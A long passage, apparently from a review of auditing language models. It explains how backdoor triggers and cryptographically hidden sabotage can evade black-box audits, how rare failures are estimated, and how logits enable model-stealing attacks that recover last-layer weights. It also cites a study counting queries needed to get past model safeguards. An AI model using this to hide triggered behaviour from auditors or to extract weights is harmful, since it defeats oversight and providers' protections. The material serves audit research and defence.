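An auditor need not stick to a fixed test population. Srivastava's second theorem allows adaptive auditors, who can ask anything. To make their choices useless, the proof scatters the triggers at random. A hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number, assigns each input a value between 0 and 1, and the inputs with values below ε are triggers. Whatever the auditor asks next, the chance of hitting a trigger is ε, so the chance of at least one hit in m queries is at most mε. If there is no hit, the auditor cannot tell the model from a safe one. The average error on the hardest model is then at least

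(εL/4)(1 − mε).

This bound is far weaker than the passive one because it contains ε in place of δ. When a hash function scatters triggers evenly over all inputs, they are on average as rare in use as in the audit. If 1 input in 100,000 is a trigger and L is 1, the bound is at most 1 in 400,000. An auditor who makes no queries and reports that the model is safe will be off by only 1 in 100,000 on average. The theorem is therefore compatible with the case for measuring failure rates by random sampling, because the error it concerns is no larger than the rare risk itself.

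The paper's abstract and full text give different versions of this result. In the abstract, which Srivastava submitted on 19 February 2026, the adaptive bound is δL/16, which would mean that even an auditor free to ask anything could miss a large risk. The full text, dated a day later, gives the weaker bound above and explains why the hash construction cannot produce the stronger one. The weaker bound is the one to rely on. However, the full text's theorem omits a condition included in the abstract, that people must use the model on a sufficiently large range of inputs. Without this condition, an auditor could ask every question that users ask.

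If each input independently has a one-in-a-thousand probability of being a trigger, each new query has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding one, however the auditor chooses it. Any auditor therefore needs at least 2,995 queries to have a 95% chance of finding a trigger.

Srivastava uses cryptography to show that there can be a large gap between testing and use even when the auditor can submit any query. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, some models can be unsafe on every input they receive in use, while no auditor with realistic computing power can tell them from safe models by querying them. Srivastava compares this result with *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which uses cryptography to hide backdoors planted during training.

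Srivastava's cryptographic theorem also assumes that the auditor cannot compute the trigger. The model checks each input for it internally, and whoever supplies the inputs in use holds a secret that lets them pass the check. If the auditor had a tool that generated passing inputs, one query would expose the model. Accidental failures do not come with a secret key, so the theorem describes sabotage by someone who keeps the key secret. Against such a saboteur, a larger query budget would not help. (Srivastava has a separate theorem for auditors who can inspect the model's internals.)

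### Searching where failures are likely

Srivastava's models are worst cases, and the paper says that typical models need not contain such triggers. Practical defenses against backdoors often exploit some structure, such as similarities among inputs with the trigger, and auditors can do the same.

Suppose the chatbot answers dangerously half the time when a question names the rare drug, and users name it once in 100,000 questions. The overall failure rate is then one in 200,000, and an auditor who samples user questions at random needs about 600,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. An auditor who suspects this drug can ask five questions about it and will miss the failure only 3% of the time. An auditor who knows only that the drug is on a list of 2,000 can ask five questions about each, which takes 10,000 queries. But if the failure occurs only when a question names a particular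 pair of drugs on the list, there are about two million pairs to try, and the same search takes ten million queries.

An auditor who searches this way can still use importance sampling to estimate how often the failure occurs in use. The auditor asks suspicious questions more often than users do, and gives each failure on them correspondingly less weight. If half of the audit's questions name the drug, each failure on those questions counts as only 1/50,000 of a failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) automates the choice of questions. Its method starts with a few queries, identifies the kinds of input that tend to fail, and repeatedly shifts its sampling towards them. For models that err on 0.01% to 0.1% of inputs, it estimates the rate with a standard error of about 1% of its value. With blind sampling, an auditor would need about 100 million queries to estimate a rate of 0.01%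 that precisely.

Other methods work even if the auditor doesn't know where the failures are, as long as some replies come closer to failure than others. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that make a model write extremely long replies, which waste computing power. They started with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest replies. They then generated variations of those prompts, accepting only those whose replies were at least as long as the shortest of the 100, until they had 1,000 prompts again. They repeated this process, keeping the longest tenth each time, until enough replies passed the target length. Each completed round multiplied the estimated probability of such a reply by one tenth.

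For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the cut-off rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. Of the last 1,000 prompts, about a third reached the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is therefore about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or one in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 queries. Blind sampling with the same number of queries would find about one such prompt on average, so at this failure rate the method does not reduce the queries needed to detect a failure. But it collects hundreds of failures, while blind sampling might find one or none.

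The savings should grow as failures become rarer, because each further factor of ten requires only 900 more queries. At that rate, a failure that occurs once in ten million prompts would take about 6,400 queries. Eshra and colleagues did not test their method at such low probabilities, but it agreed closely with direct sampling when they compared the two on open models and more common failures. Their probabilities also do not describe ordinary use, since the prompts are strings of 40 tokens generated from random numbers. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

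The method depends on a score that rises as the model gets closer to failing. Length is one such score, and a grader's rating of replies from harmless to dangerous might be another. If a chatbot answers safely until a question contains one exact phrase, no score rises as the search gets closer to that phrase, so the search is no better than blind sampling.

### Forecasting failures that have not appeared yet

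An auditor may be able to predict a failure without ever seeing it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this by estimating the probability that each test question produces the failure. These probabilities can differ enormously between questions that all get safe replies in an ordinary test. The highest probabilities in a small sample of questions give some indication of how high the probabilities will get in a large one.

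Let Q(n) be the probability that only one question in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest test questions. Suppose the riskiest question in 100 draws a dangerous reply once in 10⁵ tries, and the riskiest in 1,000 once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a fifth, from 5 to 4, and the formula implies that it will fall by a fifth again with every further factor of ten. For the riskiest question in 100,000 it is then 2.56, which means one dangerous reply in about 360 tries. The form of the curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

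Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a model write 100,000 requests, then used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. Some forecasts were far worse, so the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50.

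The direction of the error also matters. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which deals with specific outputs as rare as one in a billion, notes that underestimates can miss real failures, while overestimates cause false alarms and wasted effort. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the test questions instead of concentrating on the riskiest.

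An auditor who sees only text needs more queries than these sample sizes suggest. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues read the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the model, which such an auditor cannot do. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they instead estimated each probability by sampling at least 100 replies. At that rate, a forecast from 100 questions takes at least 10,000 queries. The forecasts were good, typically off by a factor of about 1.5, and they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any question would draw harmful instructions in more than half of its replies.

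Angell and colleagues estimate the probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered model, and reweight the results to fit the original. This requires access to the model's weights. They then used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded harmful requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions matched well. This test was easier than the one by Jones and colleagues because the set to be predicted was only a little over twice as large as the set they used. The split was also random, so nearly every request to be predicted had a differently worded version among the requests already measured.

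However, rewording a request can greatly change how often a model replies harmfully. Angell and colleagues estimate that Phi-4 gives a harmful reply to one request about belittling people for their gender five times in a trillion. With slightly different wording, the estimate is 1.5 times in a thousand. An auditor who tests only one wording of each question may therefore badly misjudge how the model will respond when users phrase it differently.

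All these forecasts assume that the test questions come from the same population as the real ones. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and note that attackers may change their questions in response to the model. They checked forecasts only up to 500,000 questions, because generating real data at the scale of a large service would cost too much. The forecasts also work only if the riskiest test questions give some warning of worse ones. If the chatbot is dangerous only when a question names the rare drug, and none of 1,000 test questions names it, the ten riskiest are ordinary questions with ordinary risks. A curve fitted to them will show how those risks grow with the number of questions, but will not reveal the danger from the drug.

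## The case for giving auditors logits and control over sampling

An auditor who gets log-probabilities and can choose how a reply begins can find out how likely a rare reply is without ever seeing the model produce it, while an auditor who sees only text has to wait for it to appear. Learning theory also supports giving auditors this access, because some simple models are practically impossible to learn from random samples but easy to learn if the learner can choose the opening words and see what follows.

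### Scoring a reply without waiting for it

Suppose the auditor fears that the medical chatbot might tell a patient to double the dose of a dangerous drug, and writes that advice as a 20-token reply. The probability of the whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the question and the tokens before it. If every token has probability one half, the reply has probability (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. By the detection formula, the auditor needs ln 20 × 1,048,576 samples, or about 3.1 million, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

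With a conditional query, the auditor supplies the question and all 20 tokens of the reply, and gets back the log-probability of each token. These add up to 20 × ln(1/2) = −13.86, and e^(−13.86) is one in 1,048,576, so a single query gives the reply's exact probability. If the service returns log-probabilities only for the next token, the auditor needs 20 queries. A service that lists only the 20 most likely tokens is enough, because a token with probability one half is always among the top two. If the reply contained a token too unlikely to make the list, the auditor would learn only that its probability is no higher than that of the last token listed.

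The score covers one wording, and the chatbot could give the same advice in many others. If 10,000 wordings were equally likely, the chatbot would give the advice almost 1% of the time, and the exact score for one wording would understate that rate by a factor of 10,000. Adding up the scores of all wordings is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ replies of this length. With sampling, the doctor can recognize dangerous advice in any wording. To measure how often the chatbot gives the advice in any form, the auditor has to combine scores with sampling.

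### Estimating the chance of any harmful reply

An auditor can combine logits with control over sampling by choosing the opening of a reply and sampling the rest. For example, the wrong "Yes" about mixing two drugs has a probability of one in a thousand. The auditor supplies the "Yes" and samples 100 continuations. The chatbot corrects itself in some of them, but the doctor marks 40 as dangerous. The probability of a dangerous reply that starts this way is therefore about 0.001 × 0.4, or one in 2,500. With blind sampling, the auditor would need about 100,000 queries to collect 40 such replies. The estimate leaves out dangerous replies with other openings, so the auditor has to repeat the procedure for each opening that seems likely to lead to one.

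The reweighting method of Angell and colleagues is more general. They draw k replies x₁, …, x_k from a second model, which they have altered so that it misbehaves more often, and estimate the original model's probability of a harmful reply as

(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

Here h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a safe one, p is the reply's probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the second. A harmful reply that the second model gives once in 100 times and the original once in a million counts as 1/10,000 of a harmful reply. The estimate is right on average if the second model can produce every reply the original can. With 500 samples, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 blind samples would usually contain no harmful reply.

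Angell and colleagues alter the model in a way that requires its weights, but the formula needs only p and q, and they list prompting as another way to get an unsafe model. An auditor with log-probabilities could instruct the chatbot to answer badly, collect the replies, and score each one as a reply to the question without that instruction. The method works poorly if the instructed chatbot words its bad advice differently from the ordinary one, because a few samples then determine nearly all of the estimate. To reduce this problem, Angell and colleagues sometimes let the altered model write only the first few tokens and the original finish the reply, much as the auditor did by supplying "Yes".

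### Audits that start from probabilities

Some audits use the probabilities a model assigns to text as evidence. For example, a publisher may want to know whether a developer trained a model on its books. A model tends to give unusually high probability to text from its training data. In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026), the auditor submits a document and gets the probability of each token given the ones before it. The auditor combines several statistics of these probabilities for each chunk of text, then reaches a verdict on the whole document. To test whether a document was in the fine-tuning data, the auditor also queries the model from before fine-tuning and compares the results. The paper calls this black-box access because the auditor never sees the weights, but an auditor with only sampled text could not carry out this procedure.

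The simulated audits by Goyal and colleagues give some idea of how much logits help with other tasks. When the developer substituted the response to a different input, an auditor who saw only yes-or-no decisions did no better than chance, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect detection. Adding the logit raised the score by 0.08 on average, and adding the hidden layers raised it by another 0.11. The gain from the logit may be larger in practice, because Goyal and colleagues chose substitute responses whose logits were similar in size to those of the real ones.

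Even complete access to the hidden layers reduced the error in estimating the gap between two groups by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is the difference between two averages of model outputs that the auditor can already see. Goyal and colleagues ran both of these tests on small classifiers with five input features, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to language models.

Goyal and colleagues also trained lie detectors on four large language models and tested them on kinds of lies absent from their training data. For one kind, in which a model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, the detectors worked best with a summary of the log-probabilities and slightly worse when they also used internal activations. They suggest that the activations contain more detail about the particular lies in the training set, so a detector can overfit to those lies.

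### What random samples cannot teach

Control over the input matters most for the most demanding audit task, predicting the model everywhere. For example, a model might write 1,000 random bits followed by one final bit that depends on a secret subset of the 1,000 positions. The final bit is 1 with probability 90% if those positions contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 with probability 90% if they contain an even number. Learning theorists call this a noisy parity. To predict the final bit, a learner has to find the secret subset.

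About 8,700 random samples contain enough information to identify the right subset. That subset predicts the final bit correctly in about 90% of samples and any wrong one in about half, so it is very unlikely that any of the roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ wrong subsets would be correct in more than 70%. But nobody can check 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, and computer scientists widely believe that no fast method exists. The obstacle is therefore computing time, and a larger query budget would not remove it.

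The auditor can find the secret subset with conditional queries. For each position, the auditor supplies an opening with a 1 in that position and 0s everywhere else, and asks for the final bit. That bit is probably 1 if the position belongs to the subset, and probably 0 if it doesn't. With logits, 1,000 queries reveal the subset exactly. Without them, the auditor can repeat each query 31 times and take the majority answer, which requires 31,000 queries and finds the whole subset at least 95% of the time. In this example, control over the opening makes the problem solvable, and logits then reduce the number of queries by a factor of about 30.

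### Learning from chosen openings

A hidden Markov model, one of the earliest kinds of language model, moves at random between hidden states and produces a visible symbol at each step. For example, an illness might pass through several hidden stages while an observer sees only the symptoms. Some hidden Markov models encode noisy parities, so hidden Markov models are hard in general to learn from random samples.

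Kakade, Krishnamurthy, Mahajan and Zhang asked whether conditional queries would help. In these queries, the learner chooses the beginning of a sequence and receives one random continuation, without probabilities. They found a fast learning method for models with a property they called high fidelity, which many hidden Markov models lack. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) removed this condition.

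Their result covers every model whose output distribution has low rank. The distribution can be written as a table with a row for every possible beginning, a column for every possible continuation, and in each cell the probability of that continuation after that beginning. The rank is the smallest number S of rows from which one can build all the others as weighted sums. A hidden Markov model's rank is at most its number of hidden states, because the beginning affects what follows only through the probability of being in each state.

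Liu and Moitra prove that the number of queries and the computing time grow only polynomially with S, the length of the sequences, the number of symbols and 1/η, where η is the allowed total variation distance between the learned model and the original. The main difficulty was that small errors multiply as the learned model generates one symbol after another. Their method avoids this by correcting the learned model's estimate of the future after each symbol. The learned model can then generate any number of sequences without querying the original again.

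### Low logit rank

Real language models do not have low rank in this sense. A likely continuation of a recipe has practically no chance of following the start of a contract, so the rows for different beginnings hardly overlap and none is a weighted sum of the others. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, therefore fill the table with logits instead of probabilities. Each row of this logit matrix belongs to a history h, which is the text so far. Each column belongs to a future f and a token z that might come after it. The cell contains

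L(z | h, f) = ln p(z | h, f) − the average of ln p over all tokens.

Subtracting the average removes the constant that all logits at a position share. A model has logit rank d if no such matrix has rank above d for any choice of histories and futures.

Suppose the chatbot answers only "Yes" or "No". The histories are its conversations with three patients, the futures are three follow-up questions, and the table gives the centered logit of "Yes".

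| Conversation so far | "Can I take it with food?" | "Can I take it at night?" | "Can I double the dose?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Patient B | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Patient C | 3 | 2 | not yet asked |

If the auditor knows that the matrix has rank 2 and that rows A and B span it, row C must be a weighted sum of those two rows. The first two columns fit only if both weights are 1, so the missing entry is 0 − 2 = −2. The auditor can therefore predict, without asking the question, that the chatbot tells patient C to double the dose with a probability of 1.8%.

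Researchers already knew that the logits for a single next token have low rank because of how language models compute them, and that this lets outsiders recover some of a model's parameters. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025), Golowich, Liu and Shetty found a similar structure in longer continuations. For a wide range of open models, they built logit matrices from up to 10,000 histories and as many futures, then measured how much each additional dimension contributed. The contribution of the i-th dimension fell roughly as i^(−α), with α slightly above 1/2 for most models and 0.536 for OLMo-7b.

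If α is above 1/2, a fixed rank is enough for any chosen accuracy, however large the matrix, but if α is below 1/2, high accuracy requires a rank that grows in proportion to the matrix, which has exponentially many rows. An untrained model had an α of only 0.374, so the structure comes from training, not the architecture. Still, 0.536 is only just above 1/2, and the fixed rank can be enormous when α is this close to the threshold.

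In another experiment, Golowich and colleagues expressed the row for a real prompt as a weighted sum of rows for scrambled, meaningless prompts. They then generated 15-token continuations of the real prompt while querying the model only on the meaningless ones. The results were closer to the model's own predictions than an earlier checkpoint's were. However, to find the weights they had to query the real prompt followed by scrambled text, so the experiment does not show that an auditor could predict replies to a prompt without submitting it.

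### Learning a whole model from its logits

Even a model of logit rank 2 can encode a noisy parity, since it only has to track whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even. Low logit rank therefore does not make a model easy to learn from samples. The main theorem of Golowich and colleagues is that any model of approximately low logit rank can be learned in polynomial time with logit queries, in which the learner submits any text and gets the logits for the next token.

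The algorithm first samples many histories of each length and picks a small basis, a set of histories whose rows can be combined to give nearly all the others. It compares rows only on a short list of test futures, because complete rows are too long to read. To predict the next token after some text, it looks for weights that combine the basis rows to reproduce the text's row on the test futures, then applies the same weights to the basis histories' next-token logits. It solves for the weights at all positions together, with a limit on their size, because updating them one token at a time would let them grow exponentially with the length of the text.

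The algorithm then checks its predictions on fresh text from the model. If a prediction fails on some future, the algorithm adds that future to the test list and starts again. Each failure exposes a direction that the list had missed, and a model of rank d has only d independent directions, so each position can have only about d failures, up to logarithmic factors. When a round of checks finds no failures, the learned model can generate text without more queries.

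Golowich and colleagues tried a simplified version on TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the learned model wrote mostly grammatical sentences, including one about a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper". The method can therefore pick up some of the structure of language, but two short samples are weak evidence that the learned model predicts the original accurately.

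### How far the theorem reaches

No real model has exactly low logit rank, so the theorem allows an average error between the true logits and the best matrix of rank d. Its guarantee is useful only if that error is below about d^(−9.5). Golowich and colleagues measured the error for OLMo2-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, using 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of up to 20 tokens, and found that it fell as about d^(−0.1).

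These exponents are far apart. Going from rank 5 to rank 500 reduces the measured error by only 37%, and halving the error takes about a thousand times the rank. At rank 10, the theorem already requires an error below about one in three billion, and a higher rank doesn't help because the requirement tightens far faster than the error falls. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge the gap and leave open whether an algorithm could avoid the dependence on d. Encouragingly, the error stayed about the same when they used a half or a quarter of the matrix, which suggests that it would not grow much in a larger one.

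The number of queries is also impractical. The bound grows as T¹³d⁴V⁴/ε⁴, where T is the length of the text, d the rank, V the size of the vocabulary and ε the allowed error of the learned model. For texts of 20 tokens, rank 100, a vocabulary of 100,000 and an error of 0.1, that is about 10⁴⁹ queries, ignoring constants and logarithms. (A step in the proof gives V in place of V⁴, which would still mean about 10³⁴.) The bound covers the worst case, and a practical method might need far fewer. The theorem is evidence that logit queries can overcome a barrier that random samples cannot, but it is not yet evidence that anyone could learn a commercial chatbot this way.

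Successfully learning the model would not ensure that the auditor finds rare faults, either. The theorem guarantees that the learned model is close to the original on typical text. If a trigger appears in one text in 100,000, a copy with a total variation distance of 1% from the original can lack the triggered behavior entirely. On inputs without the trigger, a sabotaged model can have the same logits as a safe one, so the two-model argument still holds for an auditor who sees every logit.

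### Recovering logits from samples

An auditor who can only sample can estimate logits by counting how often each token appears, but unlikely tokens take many samples to appear. Golowich and colleagues show that the number of samples needed grows as e^(2λ) when the centered logits lie between −λ and λ. An auditor who can also set the temperature avoids most of this sampling. The temperature τ divides every logit before the system draws a token, so a high temperature makes rare tokens more common. The auditor then multiplies the estimated logits by τ to undo the division.

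Suppose two tokens have logits that differ by 10 and all other tokens have negligible probability. At a temperature of 1, the less likely token appears about once in 22,000 draws, and the auditor needs about 88,000 draws to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.5. At a temperature of 2, the highest OpenAI lists, the less likely token appears about once in 150 draws, and 2,400 draws are enough. If a developer hides log-probabilities but leaves the temperature adjustable, auditors can therefore still estimate the logits, but they need more queries to do so.

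Golowich and colleagues left open whether a polynomial-time method exists for an auditor who can choose the opening but not the temperature. They point out that a sufficiently accurate method would also solve an old problem about learning certain yes-or-no functions from queries, so finding one may be difficult.

### Explanations as responses

A response can also include an explanation. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studied how much explanations help an auditor test whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature, meaning that changing only that feature can change the decision. Without explanations, the auditor can pair random inputs with copies in which only that feature is changed, and check whether the decisions differ. If they differ for 1% of inputs, the auditor needs to test about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one difference.

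A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest input that would have received a different decision. For a linear classifier, such as a simple lending model, that input lies straight across the decision boundary, so each feature changes in proportion to its weight, and a feature with no weight doesn't change. If the nearest successful version of a rejected applicant has a different postcode score, the model uses the postcode. An auditor can check this with one query, however many features there are, but the same query reveals the whole classifier because it gives the auditor the boundary's direction and a point on it.

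Anchor explanations are less reliable. An anchor is a region around the input in which the model makes the same decision. In the worst case, it contains only inputs whose decisions the auditor could already work out. Yadav and colleagues show that the auditor then needs about as many queries as it takes to learn the classifier without explanations. Typical anchors did better in their experiments. On an income dataset, the auditor needed less than half as many queries to learn the classifier equally well.

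A decision tree reaches its decision through a series of tests on individual features, and the explanation is the path of tests that the input followed. In the worst case, the auditor has to explore the entire tree, which takes about as many queries as the tree has nodes. The average number of queries over 1,000 runs, for trees up to 15 levels deep, was far lower.

| Dataset | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
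|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

All these savings depend on the explanations being true. If the developer takes both the decisions and the explanations from a different model, the auditor cannot tell from the responses alone. If only the explanations are false, the auditor can check them, but this may take more queries than the explanations save. Checking that an anchor is accurate to within Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples. Random testing without explanations needs only about 1/Δ samples to find a feature that matters for a share Δ of inputs, so Yadav and colleagues recommend it when the developer is likely to lie. Their results also do not extend to a chatbot's written account of its own reasoning, because nothing guarantees that a small change to the input would have the effect the account describes.

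### Information per response

*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin) tested how many queries it takes to get past the safeguards of seven language models. It found that the number was inversely proportional to the bits of relevant information in each response. It took about a thousand queries with text alone, about a hundred with logits as well, and a few dozen when the model's reasoning was visible.

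## The developers' case: detailed outputs reveal the model's parameters

The more detail a model's responses contain, the more an auditor can learn about the model, and so can someone who wants to copy it. A developer can spend millions of dollars on training, which it recovers by charging for queries. A customer who could work out the parameters from the responses would no longer have to pay. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, add that a copy can leak private data used in training. Someone with a copy of a spam or fraud filter can also test messages or transactions on it until one gets through.

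Researchers have since recovered parameters from several kinds of model. How much they recovered and how many queries they needed depended heavily on what each response contained.

### Confidence scores and simple models

In 2016, several companies offered to train small models on a customer's data and answer queries to them for a fee. Most returned a confidence score along with each decision. For logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no decisions, the score is

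p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + β))),

where x is a list of d features, w holds one weight for each feature, and β is a constant. Since ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β, each response gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknown numbers. With d + 1 responses, an attacker can usually solve for all of them.

Suppose a lender's model uses two features. It returns a score of 0.27 when both are 0, 0.73 when only the first is 1, and 0.12 when only the second is 1. The corresponding values of w·x + β are about −1, 1 and −2, so three queries are enough to find all the model's parameters: β is −1 and the weights are 2 and −1.

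Tramèr and colleagues tried such attacks on models they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon's service, they recovered two logistic regression models with 650 and 1,485 queries. On BigML, they recovered two decision trees with 1,150 and 4,013 queries, using the confidence scores to tell each tree's paths apart. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At BigML's prices, the 4,013 queries would have cost between about 40 cents and $20.

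An auditor needs 738 random queries to estimate a single rate to within 5 percentage points. Copying a model as simple as the first of these can therefore take fewer queries than estimating one rate for it.

Developers can make copying harder by returning only the model's decision. Against this defense, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries, but they could still make copies that agreed with the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

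### Matching accuracy and matching every output

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between accuracy, where an attacker wants a copy that performs about as well as the original model, and fidelity, where the attacker wants a copy that gives the same output as the original on every input.

If the medical chatbot answers 90% of questions safely, a copy that also answers 90% safely matches its accuracy, even if the two fail on different questions. A high-fidelity copy would give the same dangerous replies to the same questions. A competitor may be satisfied with an accurate copy, which distillation can produce without revealing any parameters. An attacker who wants to find the chatbot's weaknesses in private needs a high-fidelity copy, and recovering the parameters is the most direct way to get one.

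### How logits reveal the last layer

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, whose length is the model's width h. It then multiplies this vector by its last layer, a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W · (hidden vector).

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. LLaMA models, for example, have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and widths from 4,096 to 8,192. Every list of 32,000 logits is therefore a weighted sum of at most 8,192 columns of W, which leaves a pattern an outsider can detect.

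Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two. An attacker sends it three prompts and gets these logits.

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| "No" | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| "Maybe" | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| "Ask" | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| "Stop" | 1 | −2 | −3 |

In every row, the third number is the second minus the first. A relation like this would almost never hold among three unrelated lists of five numbers. It holds here because each list comes from a hidden vector of only two numbers, and any third vector of two numbers is a weighted sum of the first two. The table has rank 2, so the attacker learns that the width is 2.

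The first two columns also reveal most of the last layer. Suppose the true rows of W are (1, 0) for "Yes", (0, 1) for "No", (1, 1) for "Maybe", (2, −1) for "Ask" and (−1, 1) for "Stop", and the first two hidden vectors are (1, 2) and (3, 1). The attacker's two columns then equal W · G, where G is the 2 × 2 matrix with those hidden vectors as its columns. The attacker doesn't know G, but can still see relations between tokens that don't depend on it. For example, the row for "Maybe" is the sum of the rows for "Yes" and "No" in both the true layer and the recovered one, where (3, 4) = (1, 3) + (2, 1).

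A model with W · G as its last layer, and with hidden vectors adjusted to compensate, would give exactly the same outputs. Carlini and colleagues prove that for standard language models, no number of queries can remove this ambiguity completely. An attacker could in principle narrow it down to a rotation, which would about halve the missing numbers, but the researchers know of no fast way to do that.

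Log-probabilities reveal the same pattern. The attacker subtracts one token's value from all the others, which removes the constant that all the logits share. (The low logit rank that Golowich and colleagues found in longer continuations is a separate property, which arises in training.)

With real models, rounding errors keep the relations from holding exactly, so the attacker measures how much each additional dimension contributes to the table and looks for a sudden drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop became visible after collecting slightly more than 2,048 complete lists of logits.

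### Results on open and commercial models

Carlini and colleagues first tested the method on open models, where they could compare the results with the real parameters. The last column of the table gives the typical error in each recovered weight, with the best choice of G. A randomly initialized matrix would be off by about 0.02.

| Model | True width | Recovered width | Error in the last layer |
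|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

The result for GPT-2 Small looks like a failure, but the model effectively uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

Commercial services did not return complete lists of logits, but some returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let callers apply a logit bias. Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the complete lists by combining these two features over many queries. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last layers of two small models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12.

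Finding babbage's width of 2,048 took up to 4 million queries, about 2,000 times as many as would have been needed if each query had returned every token's log-probability, but it still cost only $2. Showing callers only a few tokens' log-probabilities at a time therefore multiplied the number of queries without making the attack expensive.

Carlini and colleagues also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the last layers would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it, to protect the weights. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked them not to publish the numbers.

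### How the services changed

Carlini and colleagues warned OpenAI and Google before publication, and both companies changed their services so that the attack would fail or cost more. The researchers note that another group discovered the same weakness at about the same time, which suggests that an attacker could have found it too.

Some defenses would barely hinder auditors. A developer could remove logit bias, and auditors could still use log-probabilities to score replies and reweight samples. A developer could also offer both features but forbid using them in the same query. Carlini and colleagues estimate that their attack is ten times cheaper when it can combine them, so this rule would raise the cost of attacking ada from $4 to about $40.

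Other defenses would interfere with audits. For example, adding enough noise to the logits would stop the attack but would also make the auditor's measurements less precise. If each log-probability had independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the measured probability of a 20-token reply would typically be off by a factor of about 1.6.

OpenAI once let callers submit a text and get log-probabilities for its tokens, so an auditor could have scored a complete reply in one query. In 2023, it stopped callers from combining the two settings that made this possible.

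A developer can instead change the model. The attack works only because the width is smaller than the vocabulary, so an extra, wider layer near the end would prevent it. With a vocabulary of 100,000, however, this layer would add more than 10 billion parameters. An option that needs fewer parameters is to add dimensions that carry random noise too weak to noticeably affect the model's predictions. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide.

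OpenAI still offers both log-probabilities and a logit bias on some models, so it has made the attack harder without withdrawing either feature altogether.

### How much one layer matters

An auditor could reply that the last layer is only a small part of the model. In LLaMA 65B it has about 262 million weights (8,192 × 32,000), or 0.4% of the total. In LLaMA 7B the share is 1.9%. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequence of learning this layer, and no obvious way to extend their attack to earlier layers.

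Carlini and colleagues think developers should still care, because the width gives some indication of a model's total size, which companies often keep secret. The recovered layer might also help with other attacks or reveal how a developer's fine-tuning service changes a model. These harms have not been demonstrated, and the researchers leave open whether the attack adds to the threat that distillation already poses.

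An auditor with full logits could recover the last layer without extra queries. Suppose the auditor asks the usual 738 questions and receives replies of 20 tokens each, with full logits at every position. That gives 14,760 lists of logits, well above the width of LLaMA 65B. If the hidden vectors vary enough, as they did in the larger models that Carlini and colleagues tested, the audit's records contain nearly everything the attack needs.

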